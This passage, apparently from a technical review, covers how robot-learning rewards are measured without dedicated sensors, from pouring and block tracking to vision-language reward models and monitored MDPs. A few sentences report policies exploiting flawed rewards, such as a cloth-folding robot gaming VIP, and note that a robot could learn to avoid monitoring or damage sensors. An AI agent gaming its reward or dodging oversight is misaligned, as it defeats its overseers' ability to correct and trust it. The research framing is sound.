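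Heating water and aligning two cameras also take a lot of work. *PourIt!* (Lin, Fu and Xue, 2023) avoided this by labelling whole images instead of pixels. The images showed people and a robot pouring from full containers, the same movements with empty containers, and taps turned on and off. A network learned to tell whether an image contained flowing liquid. A map of the image regions that most influenced its answer roughly covered the stream, and extra training terms made the map fit more tightly.

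The overlap between the predicted and true liquid regions, divided by the total area the two covered, was 65.9% in familiar scenes and 63.6% in new ones. This was a much smaller drop than Schenck and Fox's colour detector had, but the new scenes included milk and grape juice, which are probably easier to see than water. Pixel labels still gave better results where they existed. On pours from Schenck and Fox's data, a network trained on the thermal labels reached 69.0%, compared with 54.0% for the method that didn't use them.

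Lin and colleagues used the detected stream to steer a real robot's pour into a container. In 15 attempts per condition, the robot poured without spilling 14 times when the container stood still, 11 times when a person moved it in a line and 9 times when the person moved it randomly. An earlier method that did not detect the liquid succeeded 10, 8 and 6 times. A reward for not spilling could use the same detector because it depends on where the liquid goes, but a reward for pouring 200 ml would also need an estimate of the amount.

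### Measuring how much was poured

A camera can accurately measure the amount of liquid in a container without a neural network if the liquid and container are suitable. *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025) describes a robot that pours dyed water from a wine bottle into a transparent container. A program selects the pixels with the colour of the dye, draws a box around them and calculates the fill level from the proportions of the box. The measurements were accurate to about 1%. They would make a good reward in a laboratory, but the method needs dye, which a household robot can't add to drinks.

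*FORM* (2026) describes a robot that pours glycerol, a syrupy liquid, and makes more limited use of a camera. During one initial test pour, a program finds the liquid by colour and tracks the height of its surface. The researchers use these measurements to estimate the liquid's viscosity, or resistance to flow, and then use a simulator to choose the movements for each target volume. They fixed those movements in advance and repeated each one five times. For all six targets, the average volume was within 3.8 ml of the target. Individual pours may have missed by more, since overshoots and undershoots cancel in an average.

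Yang and colleagues' pouring robot works in harder conditions. It estimates mass from its cameras, joint positions and a force sensor in its wrist. Yang and colleagues point out that during a steady pour, the images and the arm's position hardly change while the mass keeps growing. Two images can therefore look nearly identical even though the robot should keep pouring in one case and stop in the other. To tell them apart, the robot has to keep track of how much has already flowed.

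A pouring robot that explicitly estimated mass missed its target by 13.1 grams on average. It was compared with others that didn't, including one that used π0.5, a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions directly into movements. Without force readings, π0.5 missed by 66.6 grams, and by 72.9 grams after training on almost twice as many demonstrations, so more camera data of the same kind didn't help the robot judge when to stop. The comparison doesn't show how well cameras alone could estimate mass, because π0.5 had no separate mass estimator. It also completed few pours, so its averages are based on only 15 and 12 pours, respectively.

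Two other models that used force readings still missed by 50.3 and 101.6 grams. In a simpler test, the robot replayed recorded movements and stopped pouring when the load on its wrist had fallen by a set amount. The average miss was 95.6 grams when the researchers took the fall in load directly as the poured mass, and 19.9 grams after they calibrated the load readings against a scale. The arm's movement, the container's angle and the sloshing liquid all affect the force at the wrist, so the raw readings can't replace a scale.

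Yang and colleagues' estimator adds up the estimated flow over time, so small errors accumulate. A false flow of half a gram per second would add 10 grams in 20 seconds. To prevent this, a separate set of networks detects whether liquid is flowing and sets the estimated flow to zero when it isn't. Without this step, the average error rose from 13.1 to 16.9 grams, and the robot tended to pour too little. The estimator also predicts how much liquid will still leave the container while the robot turns it upright. Without this prediction, the robot stopped only when the current estimate reached the target, and it missed by 19.1 grams.

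All these averages leave out failed attempts. The 13.1-gram average comes from 79 completed pours out of 123 attempts, and many of the others failed before pouring began because the robot didn't grasp the container. A reward model also has to score failed attempts, and nobody measured how accurate the estimates were for them.

The estimator works for new target amounts but not automatically for new containers or liquids. Without retraining, the robot missed by 10.9 grams for a target of 150 grams and by 19.7 grams for 250. For a kettle of water, an oil dispenser and a soy-sauce dispenser filled with brine, Yang and colleagues collected new demonstrations with a scale and trained a separate model for each. Even with its own model, the kettle, which pours fastest, led to average misses of 34.5 grams for a target of 200 grams and 50.7 grams for 400. The robot can therefore pour without a scale,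 but each new combination of container and liquid still requires one to collect training data.

### Tracking a block in a robot hand

Replacing motion capture means estimating an object's position and orientation from images. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, did this at OpenAI with a five-fingered robot hand that turned a block to a series of requested orientations. One setup tracked markers on the block with a 16-camera motion-capture system, while the other used a network to estimate the block's position and orientation from three ordinary colour cameras. The researchers trained the network only on rendered images of a million simulated states, varying the lighting, colours and camera positions so that the network would also work on real images. They found that rendered images were enough for good performance.

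The network could track the block without markers, but the system still needed motion capture for the hand, so the robot couldn't work outside its cage of tracking cameras. In both setups, the policy received the positions of the five fingertips from markers, because the researchers considered the hand's built-in sensors too noisy and too hard to simulate.

The camera estimate was also an input to the policy and not a reward. The policy learned in simulation, where the program knows the block's exact orientation. Its reward at each step was

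$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

where d is the angle between the current and the requested orientation, before and after the step. Reaching the requested orientation earned 5 more points, and dropping the block cost 20. To compute this reward on the real hand, a program would take d from the network's estimate. It would also need a reliable way to detect a dropped block, which could land far outside the range of positions in the training images.

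*DeXtreme* (2022) compares several later systems by how many requested orientations a hand reaches in a row before it fails, with a maximum of 50.

| How the system tracked the object | Training time | Average number in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and a neural network | 2.5 days | 23.1 |
| Markers | about 14 days | 13.3 |
| Markers | several months | 16.0 |
| Markers, with the most varied simulations | several months | 32.0 |

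The first row is *DeXtreme*'s policy, and the others come from earlier work by another group. A camera-based policy can compete with marker-based ones, but the policies were also trained differently, so the table doesn't show how much using cameras reduced accuracy.

Success at the task is also a lenient test of the tracking, because a policy can learn to cope with tracking errors. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained theirs to do so by adding noise to the simulated positions and sometimes freezing a simulated marker. Errors in a reward are harder to tolerate because they change the goal. If a reward model consistently scores the block as aligned when it is ten degrees off, the policy will learn to leave it ten degrees off.

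Cameras do worse when the fingers hide the object or each other. *DexViTac* (2026) compares camera-based hand tracking with motion-capture gloves as people do tasks such as picking fruit and using a pipette. The camera estimates jittered and jumped suddenly when the hand and the object hid each other, while the gloves gave smooth readings. The comparison comes from the gloves' own developers, but such errors are a serious problem for a reward based on changes in angle. If an estimate jumps 20 degrees towards the goal, the robot receives a reward for progress it hasn't made, and loses it only if the estimate jumps back.

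In some tasks, the robot can measure an object's position by holding it. Ibarz and colleagues describe a two-armed robot that learned to put a block into a shape-sorting cube. During training, it held the cube in its left arm, so its joint sensors gave the cube's position without external tracking. The final policy worked from camera images and didn't need that position. This way of measuring position is cheap and precise, but it works only for objects the robot can hold during training.

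### Estimating walking speed from the legs

For a walking robot, the reward usually depends on how fast or how far the body moves, and the robot can estimate this without cameras. While a foot stands still on the ground, any movement of the foot relative to the body must come from the body itself. The body's velocity is then

$$v = -(\dot{p} + \omega \times p)$$

where p is the position of the foot relative to the body, calculated from the joint angles, ṗ is how fast that position changes, and ω is the rotation rate of the body, measured by a gyroscope. A program can put this speed into a reward formula in place of the speed from motion capture.

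The formula fails if the foot slips. If a foot slides backwards at 0.1 metres per second, the formula overestimates the robot's speed by the same amount. In the worst case, a robot stuck against a wall with its feet sliding at 0.32 metres per second would get the same forward-speed reward as Minitaur at its normal walking pace. A motion-capture system would show that the body wasn't moving.

An accelerometer can help detect a slip, but it can't replace the legs for long as a way to estimate speed. If its reading is off by a constant 0.05 metres per second squared, the estimated speed is off by 0.5 metres per second after ten seconds, which is more than Minitaur's walking speed. Engineers therefore combine the two, using the accelerometer for quick changes and the legs to stop its error from growing.

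Distance is harder to estimate than speed, because a small constant error in speed adds up over a walk. The estimated distance may still be accurate enough to compare a fast gait with a slow one, but not to check whether the robot has reached a mark on the floor.

Direction is also a problem. Minitaur's original reward measured progress along one line through the room. A reward based only on speed relative to the robot's body would also be high if the robot walked in a circle and ended up where it started. A penalty on the rotation rate would discourage tight circles, but a gyroscope with a small constant error could miss a slow curve. A reward for holding a desired speed, like the one in *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, is therefore easier to compute onboard than one for distance covered in a fixed direction. To measure how much accuracy the replacement loses, researchers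 would have to record both rewards on the same walks, including some on slippery ground.

### Choosing a quantity that a robot can score

Cameras have worked best for quantities that are fully visible when the robot needs them, such as the level of dyed water in a clear container. They have worked less well for amounts that build up out of sight, most clearly poured mass. The most accurate robot that worked without dye or a clear container needed a force sensor, a running total and training data from a scale. Cameras have also worked less well for distance walked, because the robot has to add up many small estimates.

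A designer can sometimes avoid the harder measurement by changing when or how the robot is scored. For example, a pouring robot could train with a clear measuring cup and receive a reward based on the level once the liquid has settled. The reward would then not depend on images taken during the pour, which barely change. But it would work only with similar containers, and the designer would still need to check the camera's readings against a scale before removing the scale.

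## Can general-purpose video models score tasks that were never instrumented?

The reward models described so far learned from data on a limited set of tasks, so a new task usually needed new labels. A general-purpose reward model takes images of a robot and a written instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and outputs a score for any task someone can describe. With an accurate one, engineers could train robots on tasks that never had a reward sensor.

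Most of these models start from a vision-language model, a large neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to networks that measured how well an image matched an instruction. Later methods asked a vision-language model which of two images was closer to the goal. In 2025 and 2026, researchers either trained such models specifically to score progress, using large collections of robot videos, or found better ways to get a score from a model without training it.

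### Labels without an instrument

Training a reward model still takes labels. When no instrument can supply them, people can score the attempts instead. In the RoboArena project, evaluators try out robot policies on tasks they choose themselves and give each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100. The attempts include real failures, but they all use a single robot platform.

The order of frames in a successful demonstration takes no extra work to collect. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took eleven evenly spaced frames from each video and labelled them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. Their videos came from 24 datasets of robots, people and simulations. These labels measure elapsed time, which is only a rough guide to progress. If a person stops for three seconds while opening a microwave, the labels keep rising although the door doesn't move.

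Demonstrations also contain few failures, so researchers make synthetic ones from the successes. They pair a video with the wrong instruction, cut it off early or play it backwards.

*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded each of the robot's failed attempts according to how closely its video resembled those of the robot's successful attempts from the same round of training. This raised the success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 48.9% to 99.2%. However, the method can only add detail to a true reward, not replace it, because the simulator still had to identify which attempts succeeded.

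### RoboReward: scoring an attempt from one to five

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models that give a video of a whole attempt a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the task changed, 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. The training videos came from RoboArena and from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 types of robot.

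The researchers created examples of failure by using language models to write new instructions for successful videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as no progress if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short and kept the original instruction. A vision-language model then checked every new example and removed those whose score didn't fit the definitions. This left 45,072 scored examples, which the team used to train 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model.

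Without synthetic failures in its training data, the smaller model's average error on the full benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points on the five-point scale. On the RoboArena videos alone, the error barely changed (0.806 with them and 0.797 without). Part of the gain on the full benchmark is probably because the benchmark contains synthetic failures made in the same way as the training examples.

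Lee and colleagues then compared 22 models on 2,831 human-checked test examples. None of the original task descriptions in the test appeared in training. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained on robot data, came eleventh at 0.906, and the worst model had an error of 1.607. The main competing models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

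Errors varied widely between robots and scenes, which these averages don't show. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one dataset and 1.366 on another. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model on one dataset (0.395) but an error of 1.491 on another, in which a robot moves objects without grasping them. The larger RoboReward model had an error of 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot, more than twice its overall average. An engineer with a new robot therefore can't rely on the overall ranking and needs to test the model on scored attempts by that robot.

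Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks, using reward models taken from different stages of training. The more accurate the reward model was on videos held out from training, the better the policy tended to be, with a correlation of 0.83. But these reward models had learned from the same simulated tasks that the policies practised. The result therefore supports testing a reward model on held-out attempts at the intended task, but it is weaker evidence that good average accuracy across many robots predicts success on a new one.

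In the simulations, policies learned nearly as fast from predicted progress scores as from the true reward, but much more slowly from a model that predicted only success or failure.

On a physical WidowX arm, the researchers improved an existing policy on two tasks, in settings absent from the reward model's training data. They compared three sources of reward and tested each final policy 20 times.

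| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The robot clearly learned from RoboReward's scores, although neither task was instrumented. With 20 trials, the difference between 80% and 90% is two attempts, so it may be chance. The larger gap on the monkey task suggests that human labels were still better. The two reward models ranked in the same order here as on the benchmark, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

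### TOPReward: the probability of "True"

A vision-language model can also score progress without any training on robot rewards. The obvious method is to ask it how much of the task is complete, as a percentage. Open models do this badly, and Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the trouble lay in writing numbers and not in understanding the video. They instead gave the model the video so far, together with a statement that the robot completes the task, and asked whether the statement was true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True":

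$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

The score is 0 when the probability is 1 and negative when the probability is lower. It tends to rise as a successful attempt proceeds.

Chen and colleagues tested TOPReward on 497 successful episodes from their own benchmark, covering 113 tasks and four robot platforms. They measured the rank correlation between the score and the order of the frames, which is 1 if the score rises with every frame. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, TOPReward reached 0.942, compared with 0.316 for an earlier method that asked the same model for numbers. But the result depends on the underlying model. On Open X-Embodiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the earlier method (0.572) than with TOPReward (0.430). Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Gemini's interface forces every question into a chat format, which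 weakened TOPReward in other tests.

A model could get a high correlation just by detecting that time has passed, regardless of the instruction. To check for this, the researchers paired 150 videos of successful attempts with the right instruction and then with instructions from other tasks. The average score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with the wrong ones, so the score depends on the task. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The probability can't be read as the chance that the robot succeeded, because even successful attempts typically got about 19%. An engineer who wanted a yes-or-no reward would have to choose a threshold using attempts with known outcomes.

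Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores in each episode's progress curve so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. This makes the curves easy to read, but the rescaled values aren't suitable as rewards. They are available only after the episode ends, and even a failed attempt reaches 1 at some point.

The unscaled probabilities can help detect success. The team combined the answers to several questions into one score for each of 279 attempts, 129 of which were failures. With a 32-billion-parameter model, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time.

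In the physical robot test, the researchers collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks on an SO-100 arm. They trained one policy to imitate all steps equally and another to give more weight to steps after which the score rose. The weighted policy did better on all six tasks. Over ten trials, with credit for partly completed ones, it scored 10 for picking up a cube, compared with 7 for the unweighted policy, and 3 compared with 2 for putting a toy car in a box. Ten trials per task is a small sample. The test is also less demanding of a reward model than reinforcement learning, because the policy learned only from human demonstrations and could not learn through trial and error to reach situations that the model scored too highly.

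### VLAC: progress from one image to another

In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called VLAC to compare two images of the same task. Its output is positive if the second image shows more progress than the first, and negative if it shows less. For a successful video with T frames, the label for moving from frame i to a frame Δt later is

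$$c = \frac{\Delta t}{T - i}$$

In a video of 100 frames, the label for going from frame 20 to frame 60 is 40/80, or 0.5, because the step covers half of the remaining frames. The label for going back from frame 60 to frame 20 is −40/40, or −1. If the model reproduced these labels exactly, a robot that did this part of the task and then undid it would get a total reward of −0.5, so it would gain nothing by going back and forth.

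The model learned from over 3,000 hours of video of people, 1,200 hours of public robot data and 15 hours that the team recorded. The researchers set the label to zero for pairs of almost identical images, which corrects for some of the pauses in a demonstration, and for the 5% of pairs that they matched with the wrong instruction. They also trained the model to detect completed tasks, using the last 5% of each video as examples of success and the first 80% as examples of unfinished work. They left out the frames in between because it was uncertain exactly when the task was completed.

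Zhai and colleagues tested the ordering on videos played forwards and backwards and combined the correlations from the two directions into one score. On a dataset from an unfamiliar robot, the 8-billion-parameter model scored about 0.71 with the instruction alone and 0.93 with one example video of the task added. On another unfamiliar dataset, RH20T, the example raised the score from about 0.23 to 0.70. A robot's owner may have to record a demonstration of each new task, which is much less work than installing a reward sensor.

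The researchers then used the model's output as the reward for a physical arm. They report that across four tasks, the success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. With help from people during training, it reached up to 100%. They measured each success rate over only ten trials, and the starting policy had already learned from nearly 100 demonstrations. They also say training was often unstable. If the robot went some time without succeeding, its policy could deteriorate until it was nearly impossible to recover.

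### Rewarding the motion of the object

A robot can make the right movements and still fail its task. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) describe a robot that missed the handle of a microwave and pulled back anyway. VIP, an earlier reward model that scores an image by its estimated distance in time from the goal, still gave this attempt some reward.

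To avoid this, Verghese and Atkeson based their reward on the movement of the object. They collected videos of people doing the task from two public datasets filmed with head-mounted cameras. Existing software located the relevant object and tracked points on it from frame to frame, and the researchers subtracted the motion of the background to correct for the movement of the camera. They then trained a network to predict where each point would go next. When the robot tries the task, its reward at each step is

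$$r_t = \sum_{p} \max\!\left(\frac{\Delta p^{\text{pred}} \cdot \Delta p^{\text{obs}}}{\lVert \Delta p^{\text{pred}} \rVert\, \lVert \Delta p^{\text{obs}} \rVert},\ 0\right)$$

where Δp is the movement of a point between two frames, as predicted by the network or as observed in the robot's video. A point that moves exactly in the predicted direction adds 1, and a point that moves sideways or backwards adds 0. The microwave that the robot failed to grasp didn't move, so that attempt earned nothing.

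The formula compares directions and ignores distances, so a small movement of the door can earn as much reward as a large one. It also has no penalty for undoing progress, so in principle a robot could collect more reward by opening the door a little, letting it close and opening it again. Verghese and Atkeson suggest combining their reward with a model such as RoboReward, which would score the result at the end.

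The reward was tested on a physical Franka arm. For each task, a policy learned from ten demonstrations and then practised for 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The figures after practice are averages over three training runs, each followed by 20 test attempts.

| Task | Starting policy | After practice with VIP | After practice with motion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
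| Folding a cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wiping a counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

With VIP, practice made the robot worse at every task. In one cloth-folding run, the robot learned to skip the first corner, move its gripper straight to the opposite corner and stop there without folding the cloth. VIP measured the distance to an image of the finished task, and the gripper was at that corner in the image.

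The comparison somewhat favours motion prediction, because Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate network for each task, while VIP is a single model for many tasks. Motion prediction is also the least general of these methods. It needs videos of people doing the task, but no measured rewards.

### Ordering frames, predicting a value and improving a policy

Researchers test reward models in several ways, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. A model that orders frames correctly gives later stages of a task higher scores, but those scores may be on an arbitrary scale. A model is calibrated if its scores match the quantity they represent, so a predicted progress of 0.7 means 70% of the task is done. Neither correct ordering nor calibration guarantees that a policy trained on the scores will improve. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that a reward can improve a policy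 without representing progress accurately, and that an accurate progress model may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

Two tests of the same scores can rank models differently. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model ordered frames better than the 32-billion-parameter one (0.942 against 0.864), but the larger model separated successes from failures better (0.965 against 0.939).

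Wu and colleagues' progress model was poorly calibrated but still useful. Its predictions differed from the frame-order labels by an average of 0.302 on a 0-to-1 scale. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven labels, as in training, always answering 0.5 would give a smaller average error, about 0.273. Yet a policy trained on the model's scores in simulation improved its success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, close to the 60.7% it reached with the simulator's true reward.

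They ran the same test with other reward models, starting from the same policy and requesting a new score every ten steps. The policy ended at 53.4% with the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model and at 51.1% with TOPReward, both below where it started. It ended at 57.4% with Robometer, a trained model, although Robometer had been slightly worse at ordering frames on Open X-Embodiment than TOPReward with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

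These differences are small, and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward model, so another training run might change the order. RoboReward's fall of about two points could easily be chance. RoboReward also wasn't built for the way this test used it, since its training labels describe whole attempts. Still, the results show that a high rank on a benchmark of stored videos doesn't guarantee an improvement on a new set of tasks. The section "Why do policies exploit a reward model that is no longer corrected?" covers why a policy can get worse while its predicted reward rises.

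On physical robots, Wu and colleagues used reward models' scores to choose which recorded attempts a policy should imitate. They tested each policy 60 times per task. With their trained model, the success rate rose on all four tasks, including from 46.7% to 61.7% on opening a drawer. With scores from the untrained Qwen3-VL, success at opening the drawer fell to 18.3%, but success at pulling a tissue from a box rose from 8.3% to 95.0%, compared with 88.3% for the trained model. A reward model's success on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will help on another.

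### Mistakes and recovery

Ordering tests also wrongly treat the order of the frames as the correct answer. Suppose a robot drops a bottle partway through a task, so that its true progress over five frames is 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. A model that scored every frame correctly would get a rank correlation of 0.9 with time, while one that only counted frames would get 1.0.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that makes a better test possible. It contains 3,156 episodes in which a robot handles parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake, such as closing its gripper on nothing or dropping an object, and then recovers. People marked the frames in which each mistake occurred. Models that learn about setbacks from reversed videos lack this information, because a demonstration played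 backwards can show physically impossible events and may not resemble a real mistake.

The progress labels fall during each marked mistake and rise again afterwards. A rule sets the size of the fall by lowering progress no faster than it was rising before the mistake. The labels reliably show when progress reversed but not how much work was lost, because a robot that drops a bottle and one that briefly fumbles its grip can get the same label if the mistakes last equally long.

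Wang and colleagues also trained a model, REMORA, that keeps a memory of earlier images. It assigns a probability to each possible level of progress and picks the peak closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test episodes contained a mistake, its average error was 3.3 percentage points. When the researchers used the median of the same probabilities instead, the error rose to 6.0 points. SARM, an earlier model, had a slightly higher error than REMORA, at 3.5 points, but ordered the frames slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against 0.959.

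Both models learned from labelled episodes of the same tasks, on one type of robot. The study didn't include RoboReward, TOPReward or VLAC, so it doesn't show how well general-purpose models follow a mistake and recovery. Zhai and colleagues gave VLAC an example video and measured an ordering score of 0.89 on successful attempts and 0.44 on failed ones. VLAC's scores therefore differ on average between success and failure, but this doesn't show whether it can identify when an attempt goes wrong. Wang and colleagues' dataset can't test whether a model recognises a permanent failure, because every episode eventually ends in success.

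### What a video doesn't record

A video model can't distinguish outcomes that look the same on ordinary video, such as the seated and unseated pegs. A jar lid can look closed whether it is tight or loose, and a metal plate can look the same at 20°C and at 80°C. A robot wiping a table may make almost the same movements whether it presses hard enough to clean the table or barely touches it.

Small gaps are hard to detect even when they are in view. If a camera's image is 640 pixels wide and covers 64 centimetres of a table, each pixel covers a millimetre, so a half-millimetre gap is half a pixel wide. Chen and colleagues warn that TOPReward may give unreliable scores for tasks that involve precise alignment or small objects.

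A video benchmark can miss these errors because its labels have the same limitation. The people who checked Lee and colleagues' test examples judged each score from the video and the instruction. If a lid looked closed but was loose, the checker and the model could both give it a 5, and the measured error would be zero. Measuring this kind of error requires a physical check, such as testing a sample of lids with a torque gauge.

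For such tasks, a designer can use the video model for the visible part and an onboard sensor for the rest. With the jar, the designer could use the video score to reward the robot for reaching, gripping and turning the lid, and a torque reading from the wrist to determine whether the lid is tight enough to count as a success. Someone would first have to calibrate the wrist sensor against lids of known tightness.

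## What can be known about reward in states where no sensor reports it?

A reward model outputs a number for any observation, even one from a situation where nobody has measured the reward. That number is meaningful only if the logged data implies something about situations outside it. Researchers have studied this using reinforcement-learning problems in which some rewards are hidden from the agent. Their experiments are simulations of small grid worlds and simple image tasks, not robot trials. The hidden rewards are still available in the simulator, so the researchers can check the predictions against them.

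### An environment and a monitor

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The usual setup also assumes that the robot observes the reward after every step. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops this last assumption. Its example is a household robot that gets its rewards from its owner and from sensors in the home. The owner may be out, a sensor may be broken, and some rooms may have no sensor.

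A monitored MDP has two parts. The environment works like an ordinary MDP and generates a reward rᵉ at every step. The monitor is a separate process that determines whether the robot observes this reward. It has its own state, such as whether a sensor is switched on, and sometimes its own actions, such as asking the owner for a score. If the monitor is truthful, the robot receives

$$\tilde{r}_t = \begin{cases} r^{e}_t & \text{if the monitor reports the reward} \\ \bot & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

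where ⊥ marks a missing reward. The monitor can also charge for its use through a second reward, rᵐ, which the robot always observes. The aim is to maximise the expected discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, and hidden rewards count in full. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it has still done something bad, even if the floor dries before anyone sees it.

Parisi and colleagues' general definition also allows false readings, but the experiments described here exclude them. A scale that jams at 200 grams and keeps reporting that weight doesn't fit the formula above, because the reward is wrong rather than missing.

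Complete sensor loss is a simple case of a monitored MDP. The monitor reports rewards while engineers collect the log, then enters a state in which it reports only ⊥, meaning that the reward is unobserved. The robot cannot switch the monitor back through any action.

### Reward functions that fit the same log

Suppose a log D contains steps with measured rewards, and that the true reward always lies between a known minimum and maximum. If measurement noise is negligible, the true reward function could be any member of the set

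$$C(D) = \{\, r : r(s_i, a_i) = r_i \text{ for every step in } D, \;\; r_{\min} \le r(s,a) \le r_{\max} \text{ everywhere} \,\}$$

Each new reward measurement can rule out some of the reward functions that fit the earlier measurements. After the sensor is lost, the robot can't rule out any more, however long it works, because it still learns what its actions lead to but not how much reward those outcomes earn.

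*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three actions. Going right leads to a snake, and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the robot can never observe which. In the paper's later experiments, the snake is worth −10, the gold 0.1 and the treasure 1. With those values, the log determines the rewards for right and up, but the reward for left could be anything from −10 to 1. Left is the best choice if its reward is above 0.1, and otherwise up is.

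*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) calls a problem solvable if at least one policy is optimal under every reward function that the robot can't rule out. Otherwise the problem is unsolvable, as in the treasure example. An unsolvable problem is hopeless if each policy is optimal under at least one of the remaining reward functions. A robot that never observes any reward faces a hopeless problem, since a constant reward would fit its data and make all policies equally good. The treasure problem isn't hopeless, because going right is not optimal under any of the remaining reward functions.

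By this definition, a problem can be solvable even if one of its rewards is hidden. If the designer knew that going left was worth at most 0.05, going up would be best under every reward function still possible. Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter definition, which counts a problem as unsolvable if it has a reward the robot can never observe.

A robot with a good log of rewards is better off than one that has never observed a reward, but the log covers very few states. In the journal version of their study, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) calculate that a simulated plant-watering task on a 100-cell grid has more than 10²¹ states. In ten million steps, a robot could visit at most one in a hundred trillion of them. A robot with a camera will hardly ever receive exactly the same image twice.

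By itself, the log determines almost nothing about reward in the situations the robot will meet after it loses its sensors. Predicting reward there also requires an assumption about which situations are similar enough to have similar rewards. In a reward model, this assumption is unstated and follows from the inputs the engineers chose, the network's structure and the way training adjusts the network.

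The robot may clearly observe that a situation is new, unlike in the case of the peg that only looked seated, and still have no data on the reward there.

### Why a missing reward isn't a zero

Two simple ways to handle missing rewards without a reward model are to record each one as zero and to discard the steps without a reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested both on a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward is 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, −1 for watering a wet plant, and −0.2 for pouring water on the floor. The plants gradually dry out again, and an episode lasts 100 steps.

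In this experiment, the robot could ask for monitoring at any step, with a penalty of 0.2 each time. It had to ask while learning because it would otherwise never observe a reward, but the best final policy was to water correctly and never ask.

Recording missing rewards as zero makes monitoring look more valuable than it is. The robot earns a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, minus 0.2 if it asks for monitoring. With monitoring, the recorded reward is 0.8. Without it, the recorded reward is 0, although the true reward is 1. Asking therefore seems to gain 0.8 when it actually loses 0.2. The zeros also hide mistakes, because watering a wet plant without monitoring is recorded as 0 instead of −1. The robot trained this way ended up asking for monitoring continuously. These differences in recorded reward explain why it asked when it watered a plant, but not why it also asked while it was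 only moving around, when asking still reduced its reward.

The robot that discarded steps without rewards learned to ask for monitoring whenever it watered a plant. It had no training data on watering without monitoring, so it couldn't learn that unmonitored watering helps a plant just as much.

A third robot used a reward model trained only on monitored steps. The model's predictions served as the reward for all steps, monitored or not. This robot soon stopped asking for monitoring and came close to the best possible return, averaged over ten training runs. In a preliminary test, however, performance declined after about six million steps, and the robot started asking again. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the networks had become less able to learn after so much training.

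Conversely, in a task where most rewards are penalties, zeros in place of missing rewards make unmonitored places look attractive, because nothing bad seems to happen there. Parisi and colleagues warn that a robot shouldn't learn to escape negative feedback by avoiding monitoring or damaging sensors.

If all the reward sensors failed and the robot recorded zeros as rewards, it would gradually lose what it had learned. Repeated updates would shrink every Q estimate towards zero until no action looked better than another. In Haarnoja and colleagues' algorithm, the robot would be maximising only the bonus for randomness. Discarding steps without a reward would do less damage, but the robot would discard every step and so stop learning.

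Yu and colleagues' success with zero rewards doesn't contradict this, because their stored dataset also contained true rewards for the task. After a robot loses its sensor, its new experience contains no true rewards to offset the zeros. In the watering experiment, the robot's own choices also determined which rewards were missing, so the zeros systematically favoured some actions over others.

### The unmonitored half of a room

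In their next experiment, Mohammedalamen and Bowling removed the option to ask. The robot always observed its rewards in the left half of the room and never in the right, so the reward model learned only from steps in the left half. Both halves had the same number of plants and the same rules.

The robot watered plants properly in both halves and earned similar rewards in each. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the negligible difference to the walls, which made some positions on the right look different from any on the left.

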